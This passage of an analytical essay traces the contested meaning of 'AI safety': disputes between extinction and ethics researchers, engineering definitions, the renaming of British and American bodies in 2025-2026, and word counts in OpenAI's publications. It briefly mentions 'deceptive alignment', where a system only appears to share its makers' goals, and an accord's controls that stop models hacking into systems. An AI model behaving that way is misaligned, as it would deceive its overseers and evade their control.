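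Harris was asking a question about priorities. As a definition, her remark would be a mistake, because existential risk in the technical sense concerns the survival or prospects of humanity, which no single assault can threaten. Wang takes her to mean "safety for whom?", and points out that people who fear extinction may find this beside the point, since their answer is everyone, including the woman in the example. The speech broadened the term only for that argument, and researchers could still say "existential risk" and be understood.

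### Yudkowsky's suspicion

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in March 2024 that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects that need different names. He added that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were deliberately stretching every term for work to prevent extinction, "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

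His complaint doesn't depend on there being a conspiracy. People worried about extinction spent years persuading others to take "AI safety" seriously. Once governments began to fund work under that name, people working on bias, privacy and employment could claim a share of the money, though they had done little to build the name's reputation. According to Albergotti, a small group concerned with catastrophe had been the term's main users for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias or surveillance had until recently thought of themselves as working in separate fields. Critch and Krueger's remark about fairness also suggests this.

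Others feared that controversy over bias would spread to everything else called safety. Someone at a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that "AI safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests later used this association to dismiss fears about unemployment and extinction, though he isn't sure how well it worked.

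Albergotti made a practical argument. He asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm, also handling discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. No single body could do all of this well. That is a good reason to divide up the work, but a weaker reason to narrow the meaning of "safety". The word "health" covers both surgery and the inspection of drinking water, even though different people do them.

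The evidence for Yudkowsky's account of motives is thin. He called it a guess, and the article contains no document or admission to support it. By Krueger's and Critch's accounts, people on his own side of the dispute had broadened the meaning of "safety" years earlier because they found that helpful. Lazar and Nelson argued publicly for a broad meaning and wanted protection from "current and potential dangers". Some critics on the ethics side rejected the term. Chen, of the research organisation Data & Society, urged people who care about present harms to resist the "AI safety" banner.

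A more mundane possibility is that people confused the two uses of "safety" by accident. Social media companies have long had "trust and safety" departments, which deal with problems like pornography and racist abuse. Someone who moved from one of these to an AI company could call a chatbot's insults a safety problem without having thought about extinction. A few people may then have taken advantage of the confusion.

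Critch had used the same example as Yudkowsky in the Future of Life Institute interview, but gave his colleagues different advice. He said that people who think extinction is worse than unfair lending shouldn't get angry with those who worry about lending, because both groups were trying to make computer scientists admit that their work could do harm. He still wanted separate names. One can accept Yudkowsky's case for precision and reject his theory about why the names became mixed up.

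### The charge from the ethics side

Many ethics researchers give the opposite account. Chen describes a then-forthcoming study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who suggested treating "AI safety" as the name of a community instead of a concept. According to Chen, this community is well funded and well connected, fears extinction above all, and increasingly sets the terms of public debate. The study later appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast about the special issue, quotes its claim that shaping discourse about the AI industry is "itself a form of power".

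The loss these critics describe is mostly a loss of attention. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* comes from human rights advocates who had worked since the mid-2010s on facial recognition and on programs that score criminal defendants for risk. They now want to reclaim the discussion of safety for neglected perspectives. In ordinary English, a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match is plainly a safety issue. If officials take "AI safety" to mean only superintelligence, people who campaign against such arrests have to find another way to get officials' attention.

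Nelson denies that her side broadened the definition of safety. She told Albergotti that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, that trust and safety teams built on this, and that such work always defined safety broadly. In her view, the United States stayed consistent with that definition, while the British government tried to narrow it by limiting its new AI Safety Institute to technical questions about future advanced systems.

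She is right that "safety" had a broad meaning inside technology companies. But "safe algorithmic systems" and "AI safety" are different phrases, and her quoted remarks include no early example of a bias researcher using "AI safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) aims to unite the two fields, yet it still traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Her account of Britain is also too simple. The summit paper listed bias, and Fearnley and Habli quote the British institute as counting "biased outputs and reasoning" among the properties relevant to safety, though listing a subject does not show how much an institute spends on it.

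It is harder to show that concern about extinction crowded out work on present harms. *AI safety on whose terms?* opens by noting that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their trust and safety teams. The timing suggests a connection, but the companies might have made the cuts anyway. Fear of catastrophe may even have drawn more attention to present harms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) suggests that the severity of the worst possible outcomes helped give "AI safety" its prominence and broad scope.

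Chen also objects that "safety" is the wrong word for the problem, whoever defines it, including ethics researchers. He borrows this argument from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who studied how President Truman's administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs. The administration promised a right to safety, which it understood as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful police violence look legitimate, so reformers ended up modernising police departments. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly lead to audits and reporting rules while companies continue to extract data and weaken workers' bargaining power.

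On Wang's account, "AI safety" can mean different things to different people without anyone having captured the term. He calls it a "boundary object", something that lets different communities cooperate on a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, used "safe" for matters ranging from civil rights to biosecurity. This looseness becomes a problem when someone has to write a rule. Wang compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses, and a model could meet either standard while failing the other.

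### Fearnley and Habli's case for concept creep

Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York, think both camps have moved away from the older definition used by safety engineers, which covers unacceptable risks to health, property and the environment. Industries differ on which risks are acceptable, and deciding this always involves a value judgement.

Fearnley and Habli argue that this definition developed around machines that could do only certain kinds of harm. A nuclear power station was largely a closed system, with well-understood ways of failing. Modern AI systems adapt, hold conversations and spread quickly through many parts of society, so they can cause harms that older machines couldn't. The concept of safety expanded to include these harms as they emerged.

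The first expansion they describe is horizontal, to new kinds of harm. One is systemic injustice, where a system helps maintain unfair treatment of whole groups or weakens democratic institutions. As evidence, they cite the summit paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report and the article by Lazar and Nelson. The other is existential risk, for which they cite a description of AI safety practitioners by Ahmed and colleagues, and a European network that defines the field as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI. They count existential risk as a new kind of harm, and not just death on a larger scale, because it includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value.

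The second expansion is vertical, meaning that the term comes to cover milder harms. Engineers traditionally counted trauma but not low mood. Researchers now propose that safety tests for chatbots should cover users' emotional wellbeing, since some people become dependent on chatbots or distressed by them. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that are likely to cause "psychological harm" but doesn't define the phrase, and some scholars want it read broadly. Fearnley and Habli think that concern for vulnerable people drives much of this expansion, because a conversation that hardly affects most users may badly hurt a few.

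Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good overall, but name benefits and drawbacks. Developers may look beyond data and model design to the people and institutions around a system. They may also write better safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry developed the idea more than sixty years ago. If "safety" might mean many things, the developer has to say which harms the argument covers and who is protected from them. The drawbacks are the quarrels described above, the danger of giving one discipline more than it can handle, and "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept stops being useful in practice.

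Fearnley and Habli chose their texts to illustrate their argument and did not sample them, so the examples show that all these broad uses exist but not how common they are. The examples also don't show that any one group changed what it meant by the term. The old meaning comes from engineering standards and the new ones mainly from AI researchers, governments and campaigners of the 2020s, so Fearnley and Habli could equally be describing groups with different vocabularies coming into contact.

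The result also depends on the starting point. If we start with the accidents of 2016, extinction is an extreme case of the original subject, and a chatbot that unintentionally distresses people was always covered. For a trust and safety team, extinction is the new subject, since racist abuse was already part of its work. If AI safety covers any harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, there has been no creep.

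Even the engineering baseline is not entirely fixed. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical terms, adds harm to "the mission" to the usual list of people, property and the environment. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, starts by defining safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment, then notes that someone must decide whose interests count as part of the "environment". Wang goes further and says that the Blueprint's approach, including on discrimination, draws on conventional safety science. The engineers' wording can therefore cover much of what Fearnley and Habli class as expansion, depending on who applies it.

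### Meeting the intent and being safe

Safety engineers have another objection, which doesn't depend on any list of harms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a March 2023 report for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argued that AI developers had confused safety with alignment. Several works from 2026 pursue related points.

Engineers distinguish between system requirements, which are what the people who want a system need from it, and safety requirements, which are limits on what the system may do to others in the process. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that system requirement and still cause a crash, so the matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to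 accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

Khlaaf argues that alignment with people's intentions or values is a system requirement, and that treating it as safety has let developers "abdicate safety" by checking only that a system does what it is meant to do. Such a system can still cause harm if the intent is harmful, as when a hiring system rejects women because the employer wants to hire men. A well-meant system can also cause harm if nobody has investigated its effects. She thinks this misuse of terms matters because "safe" suggests that a product has met established engineering standards, which gives the public false confidence. In its strongest form, the engineers' capture claim is that AI companies gain a reputation that other industries earned through decades of inspections and accident reports.

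Khlaaf applies the engineering definition to ethical harms too. One of the hazards in her report is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and she rates its likelihood and severity as she would any other hazard. Deceptive behaviour by advanced AI can be analysed in the same way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticises the safety cases that leading AI developers now write, works through an example that includes "deceptive alignment", where a system only appears to share its makers' goals. The disagreement here is about method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises tests that report a fixed score for leaving out the likelihood and severity that engineers mean by risk.

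Khlaaf's premise about alignment has held up fairly well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that much current research in practice takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". But it treats assurance, the wider process of determining whether a system performs as expected, separately. Khlaaf shows that the confusion is possible and that loose definitions make it more likely. Because she argues from definitions, she doesn't show how often it has led a developer to release a dangerous product.

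*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) explains why alignment researchers would gain little by returning to Yudkowsky's definition, under which a system that causes a disaster was never aligned. An aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none, so outcomes alone can't show whether a system is aligned. The paper recommends judging alignment against a target fixed in advance. Developers can test for that before they release a product, but passing the test doesn't answer Khlaaf's question about harm to other people. If they define alignment by good outcomes instead, an aligned system is safe by definition, but they may have to wait for the outcomes to learn whether they have built one.

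## What the renaming of public bodies and summits shows

In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 "safety" had disappeared from the names of both institutes, the summits, and the American institute's consortium of companies and universities. Official names are useful evidence because they change on a known date, and the officials who change them usually have to give a reason.

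| Earlier name | Later name | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit, then AI Impact Summit | February 2025, then February 2026 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| AI Safety Consortium | Artificial Intelligence Consortium | May 2026 |
| CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |
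| Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Super Intelligence Office | 13 November 2026 |

The American institute and the consortium both belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

### Britain drops bias and keeps human control

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the name was changed to reflect the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The release adds that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

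This sounds like a change of remit, but Kyle promised in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". In Munich he used the present tense, saying that the staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Ten days later he told the UK Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

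The word "always" slightly overstates the case, because the institute had earlier counted biased outputs among the properties relevant to safety. Bias was probably a small part of the institute's stated remit, and ministers disowned that part.

The government still did some work on bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department dealt with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run with the Home Office, and was told to test models from any country.

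It also kept the subject that people worried about extinction care about most, loss of control. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control", and that losing control of highly advanced systems would be catastrophic. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* therefore describes the change too narrowly. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which would have suited its old name equally well.

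### How security differs from safety

Engineers usually use "safety" for protection from unintended harm and "security" for protection from deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows something went wrong. But a checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the message on purpose and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

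The paper defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience to intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. It separates the two because a system can have one without the other. A self-driving car might drive safely but be easy to hack, and a medical AI might protect its data but harm patients because of bias.

By these definitions, the hiring program that marks women down and a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal both have safety problems, since nobody attacked either system. A government that replaced "safety" with "security" in this strict sense would drop the central concerns of both ethics researchers and extinction researchers.

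Kyle was using "security" in another sense, to mean the protection of the country. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen threatens national security, even if he never has to break the chatbot's defences. This sense could also include accidents if they were serious enough. Kyle cited a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. That report treats malicious use as a safety matter, so it covers many of the same risks as the British institute for "security".

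The two words also belong to different professional communities. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, an October article for *Time*, describes them as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. A month earlier Lee (2026), writing as a security practitioner in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that cybersecurity, forensics and incident response were not represented at a briefing for American senators on the dangers of AI. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks AI might kill everyone.

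Some critics object to "safety" researchers claiming problems that other fields already study. The October 2026 essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues against treating AI's contribution to biological risk as an AI safety problem, to be solved by methods such as alignment. The essay argues that AI amplifies existing risks, so the remedy is largely better preparation for pandemics. But it also says that cybersecurity has no culture of modelling catastrophic risk, which people worried about extinction have thought about a great deal. Handing the whole subject to the security profession would therefore leave a gap.

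### The American institute, its consortium and the summits

The American institute came close to keeping "safety" in its name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them had seen a draft press release that gave the institute largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a name without "safety".

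In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival countries' systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list of tasks includes neither bias nor loss of human control, though "such as" allows for other risks.

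Lutnick did not object to the everyday word "safe". At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he said that people want somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?", and then ruled out regulation, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement from an advocacy group that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". The mandate partly supports both readings, because the government kept testing models for dangerous abilities but also gave the testers the job of helping American companies compete.

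In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium, which it had set up in 2024 to bring outside organisations into its work on AI safety. According to The National, the change was meant to reflect "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption. NIST also wanted to carry out a recommendation in President Trump's AI Action Plan. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including ones on chemical and biological security, risks and impacts, and the bias and limitations of generative tools. The consortium therefore has a group working on bias, a subject British ministers had taken care to disclaim, even though its name no longer includes "safety".

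The summits are weaker evidence because each has its own host and no permanent staff. France and India chose "Action" and "Impact" for meetings whose agendas gave more room to investment and the uses of AI. These names show that the host governments had different priorities, not that any of them changed its mind. The names were also used loosely. South Korea called its 2024 meeting the AI Seoul Summit, but British ministers called it the "Seoul AI Safety Summit" when reporting to the UK Parliament. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting, kept "safety" in its title even as the summits dropped the word.

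### Did fairness make "safety" vulnerable?

The renamings partly test the worry that "AI safety" would come to mean "woke AI", and that hostility to work on fairness would then spread to research on bioweapons and uncontrollable systems.

Britain provides the best support. The government said the institute would not focus on bias in the press release, the speech, the statement to Parliament and the letter to Onwurah, though a minister can explain what a security institute does without mentioning bias. Somebody evidently thought the old name suggested work on bias and free speech, and that the suggestion was harmful. Kyle gave milder reasons, saying that the new name better reflected the institute's focus and brought the institute into line with public expectations.

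The American evidence is mixed. The 2024 Republican platform, as The National quotes it, said that President Biden's executive order on AI "hinders AI innovation, and imposes radical left-wing ideas". That objection is economic as well as political, and it is to the order, not the word "safety". Lutnick's complaint about censorship may have concerned bias, but he complained about regulation at the same time. The consortium fits the theory worst. If fairness had been the main problem with the word, NIST would probably have dropped the work on bias and kept "safety", but it did the opposite.

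A change of government explains the timing in America, where Trump took office in January 2025 and his officials revised much of what Biden had set up. It doesn't directly explain the British renaming, because Labour had been in power since July 2024 and its ministers had previously promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute's role. They may have wanted to stay close to the new administration in Washington, but their public statements don't show it.

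Industrial policy could explain why all three bodies were renamed. The British press release presented the institute as a way to increase public confidence in AI and speed up AI adoption, and announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. Lutnick's department called its new centre "pro-innovation", and NIST gave the consortium the job of promoting adoption. Governments that hoped to persuade voters to support AI had a reason to avoid a word that reminds people of danger, and they would have had the same reason if "safety" had only ever meant preventing extinction.

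Motives like these are easy to find afterwards, and several could have operated together. Still, the link with fairness probably made the word less attractive in Britain. In America, hostility to regulation could have been enough on its own.

### "Super intelligence" becomes an official word

In September 2026 the American government adopted the term "superintelligence", which came from the theory of extreme risk. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field.

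On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows, including on websites and in reports and policy documents. Older regulations and contracts can keep the old terms. The order's full text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

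The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The Hindustan Times instead infers that the motive was AI's growing unpopularity, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Trump went further than his order in a post on 8 October, which said that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY" but mentioned no penalties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

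The order takes its definition of super intelligence from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. The hiring program falls far short of Bostrom's definition but meets this one, so a federal agency that wrote about it should now call it Super Intelligence. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts find the term "more aspirational than accurate".

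The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one, but only Congress can write it into law. Until the definition changes, a researcher who warns an American official about superintelligence may have to explain that she doesn't mean ordinary software such as spam filters.

Trump used the term more narrowly in another document that he signed the same day. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and it concerns "frontier models", the most advanced systems. As Arnold & Porter describe it, the companies agreed to four layers of checks:

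- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

Much of this is recognisably AI safety work under another name. The accord covers dangerous capabilities, misbehaving models and outside checks, which people worried about catastrophe have long focused on. But it is voluntary, so its text doesn't show that companies have adopted these ideas in practice.

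Elsewhere "super intelligence" has a more competitive meaning. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a body to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The force must also report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. Washington calls its talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can hold the same talks under both names, so the American name is not evidence that China has agreed to discuss machines smarter than people.

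### When the name and the work change separately

Most of the renamings that followed Trump's order changed little besides the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role in almost the same words as CAISI's, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes an official assurance that the office's existing programmes "will continue uninterrupted under the new banner". The Marine Corps told its staff to adopt the new term but kept the same rules on privacy, security and responsible use.

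The larger change at CAISI came while its name stayed the same. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and that the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. These changes came before Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence", so anyone tracking only the names would have missed them.

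The centre still does some public work, and NIST has announced guidance from it on handling incidents during "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". But its annual budget is only about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration's tendency to treat model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

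Outsiders can't check the consortium's new name against its work in this way. FedScoop reports that NIST has shared no public records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since 2024, so they have little to compare with the new list of task groups.

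## What word counts show: OpenAI's publications from 2015 to 2025

A company's everyday vocabulary changes more gradually than an official name does, over hundreds of blog posts and papers. The simplest way to track it is to count words, and researchers have done this for almost ten years of OpenAI's publications.

### How to count a word

The researcher first assembles a corpus, a defined collection of texts, and dates each text. The choice of texts limits what the count can show. For example, Northeastern University's *Analysing AI Ethics Using AI* describes counting the words in the reading lists for two courses on AI ethics and responsible AI. "Ethics" would probably be common there even if it had fallen out of use elsewhere.

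Next, she groups the forms of each word, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count together. She then counts the mentions in each year and divides by the total number of words in that year's texts:

*f*(*w*, *t*) = 1,000,000 × *n*(*w*, *t*) ÷ *N*(*t*)

Here *n*(*w*, *t*) is the number of times the word *w* appears in year *t*, and *N*(*t*) is the total number of words in that year. The result, *f*, is the word's relative frequency, in mentions per million words.

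Dividing by the total number of words matters because organisations often publish more as they grow. Suppose a company writes 100,000 words in one year and mentions safety 50 times. Five years later it writes 400,000 words and mentions safety 200 times. The raw count has quadrupled, but only because the company wrote four times as much. The relative frequency is 500 per million words in both years.

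The same problem arises when people count papers. *Brainrot* (2026) reports about 600 papers on AI safety at leading AI conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. The number more than tripled, but safety's share of all papers at those conferences rose only from about 9% to about 12%.

If the total number of words, *N*(*t*), is missing, a researcher can still compare how common two words are in the same texts. Dividing one word's relative frequency by the other's cancels *N*(*t*) and leaves the ratio of their raw counts. But a change in this ratio could come from either word.

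### Safety and alignment on OpenAI's website

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo of the University of Illinois collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website, along with 180 machine-readable publications, all dated between December 2015 and July 2025. They removed footnotes and references from the web articles, reduced words to their dictionary forms and grouped related terms into 75 concepts. They also checked by hand how OpenAI used the word "ethics" and how it labelled its articles.

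These are some of their counts for the web articles. The ratio in the fourth column follows from the second and third.

| Year | Safe/safety | Alignment | Alignment per mention of safety | Policy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 143 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 2 | 0.07 | 83 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 5 | 0.04 | 27 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 4 | 0.15 | 10 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 4 | 0.17 | 11 | 2 |
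| 2022 | 64 | 57 | 0.89 | 20 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 37 | 0.10 | 92 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 40 | 0.06 | 122 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 18 | 0.06 | 57 | 3 |

Wilfley and colleagues don't print the total number of words for each year, so their table doesn't give relative frequencies, but it does allow some cautious conclusions about them. Mentions of "safety" rose almost elevenfold between 2022 and 2024, from 64 to 687. Unless OpenAI published about eleven times as many words on its website in 2024 as in 2022, the share of those words that were "safety" went up. Mentions of "alignment" fell from 57 to 40 over the same period, so its share went down unless the number of words published shrank by nearly a third, which seems unlikely for a company growing so fast.

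The ratio of "alignment" to "safety" fell from 0.89 to 0.06, almost entirely because OpenAI used "safety" much more often. It used "alignment" nearly as often as before, and if it had used the word 57 times again in 2024, the ratio would still have dropped to 0.08.

Starting in 2022 also makes the fall look larger. That year, when the InstructGPT paper on training models with human feedback came out, "alignment" was almost as common on the website as "safety". It had never come close before. In 2019 the ratio of "alignment" to "safety" was 0.04, slightly lower than in 2024. The balance between the words was therefore almost the same in 2019 and 2024, although it shifted sharply toward "safety" between 2022 and 2024.

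The jump to 121 mentions of safety in 2019 coincided with Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated environments for testing learning agents. Wilfley and colleagues pick out "safety gym environment" as one of that year's phrases, so some of the mentions are probably the product's name. The drop from 687 mentions in 2024 to 322 in 2025 is mostly because the corpus ends in July. At the same pace, the full year would have reached about 550.

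### Two meanings of "policy"

The column for "policy" is easy to misread. OpenAI's website used the word 143 times in 2017, only 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. These counts alone don't show that the company was keenly interested in government in 2017, lost interest, and regained it after ChatGPT made AI a political issue.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A chess program's policy, for example, determines its move in each position. Wilfley and colleagues found that "policy" mostly had this meaning in 2017 and 2018, in phrases such as "policy gradient" (a method of improving the rule by small steps) and "train policy". In 2023 and 2024, the word appeared in phrases about governance, such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals".

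A keyword count for "policy" combines its two meanings. To separate them, Wilfley and colleagues extracted frequent two-word and three-word phrases and looked at which words appeared beside "policy". More elaborate methods represent a word's whole context as numbers and group similar uses automatically, but here the neighbouring word is usually enough to tell which meaning is intended.

Wilfley and colleagues call the change in "policy" a semantic drift. That fairly describes the website as a whole, since its average use of the word changed. But both meanings, rules for people and rules for agents, are older than OpenAI, and machine-learning researchers still call an agent's rule a policy. OpenAI started publishing more about rules for people and less about rules for agents, which could happen even if no employee changed what they meant by the word.

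The words used alongside "safety" changed too. Early phrases included "concrete safety problem", which recalls the 2016 research agenda about the cleaning robot. Wilfley and colleagues found "safety bounty" and "safety incident" in publications from 2020 to 2022, "safety risk" and "safety security committee" in 2023 and 2024, and "safety check" and "safety testing" by mid-2025. The later phrases mostly concern procedures and organisation. They don't show whether a safety check was meant to catch, for example, help with a bioweapon or a sexist joke.

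The corpus also includes a 2024 article about OpenAI's commitment to child safety. The 687 mentions in that year therefore cover several subjects, and the total can't show whether the people worried about extinction gained or lost influence at OpenAI. Finding that out requires reading the documents. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) takes this approach to several companies' public statements about safety, examining how they establish authority and responsibility.

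### Did OpenAI absorb ethics into safety?

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "absorbed *ethics* into a *safety* and *alignment* framing" and increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics. If they are right, there is some good evidence for the ethics side's charge of capture, at least at one very influential company.

The word "ethics" is rare on OpenAI's website. Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%, contain any form of it. Eleven use it once, and the other five use it two or three times. It appears most often in a 2024 announcement that OpenAI had appointed Scott Schools as chief compliance officer, and it appears there only because his old job title at Uber was "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer". Most other uses are in stock phrases such as "ethical standards". OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them use "ethics" in the text.

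These figures don't quite agree with the yearly table. If eleven articles use the word once and five use it two or three times, the total should be between 21 and 26 mentions, but the yearly counts add up to 16. Since 16 is also the number of articles that use the word, the "ethics" row may be a count of articles instead of mentions. The "safety" row can't be a count of articles, because its figure for 2024 is larger than the number of articles in the whole corpus. Alternatively, the computer's list of word forms may have left out some that the researchers found by hand, such as "unethical" or "ethicist". It isn't clear from the published article which explanation is right.

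The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison with safety, which appeared 1,688 times on OpenAI's website over the period. Even on the highest estimate for ethics, safety was at least 65 times as common.

But the counts don't support the claim that "safety" absorbed "ethics". The count for "ethics" is zero before 2019 and peaks at seven, in the same year that the count for "safety" peaks. If "safety" had replaced "ethics", we would expect "ethics" to be fairly common at first and then to fade as "safety" spread.

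The relative frequency of "ethics" may still have fallen. The yearly count rose from two in 2019 to seven in 2024, so its share fell if the website's output grew more than three and a half times, which is quite possible. But with numbers this small, a single article can change the trend, and Schools's former job title could account for up to three of the seven.

OpenAI's papers offer slightly better evidence of a decline. The three that mention ethics most appeared in 2018, 2019 and 2020, with 9, 11 and 12 mentions. OpenAI wrote two of them with outside co-authors, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such partners encourage more explicit discussion of ethics. That's reasonable, but three papers are too few to establish a trend.

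Wilfley and colleagues also found some form of "ethics" in 31 of the 180 publications, or 17%, compared with 3.8% of the web articles. They take this to mean that OpenAI uses the word more when it addresses academics. Some of the gap may simply reflect the length of the documents. Suppose OpenAI used "ethics" at random about once in every 20,000 words, whoever the audience was. The chance that a text of *L* words contained it at least once would be about

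1 − e^(−*L*/20,000).

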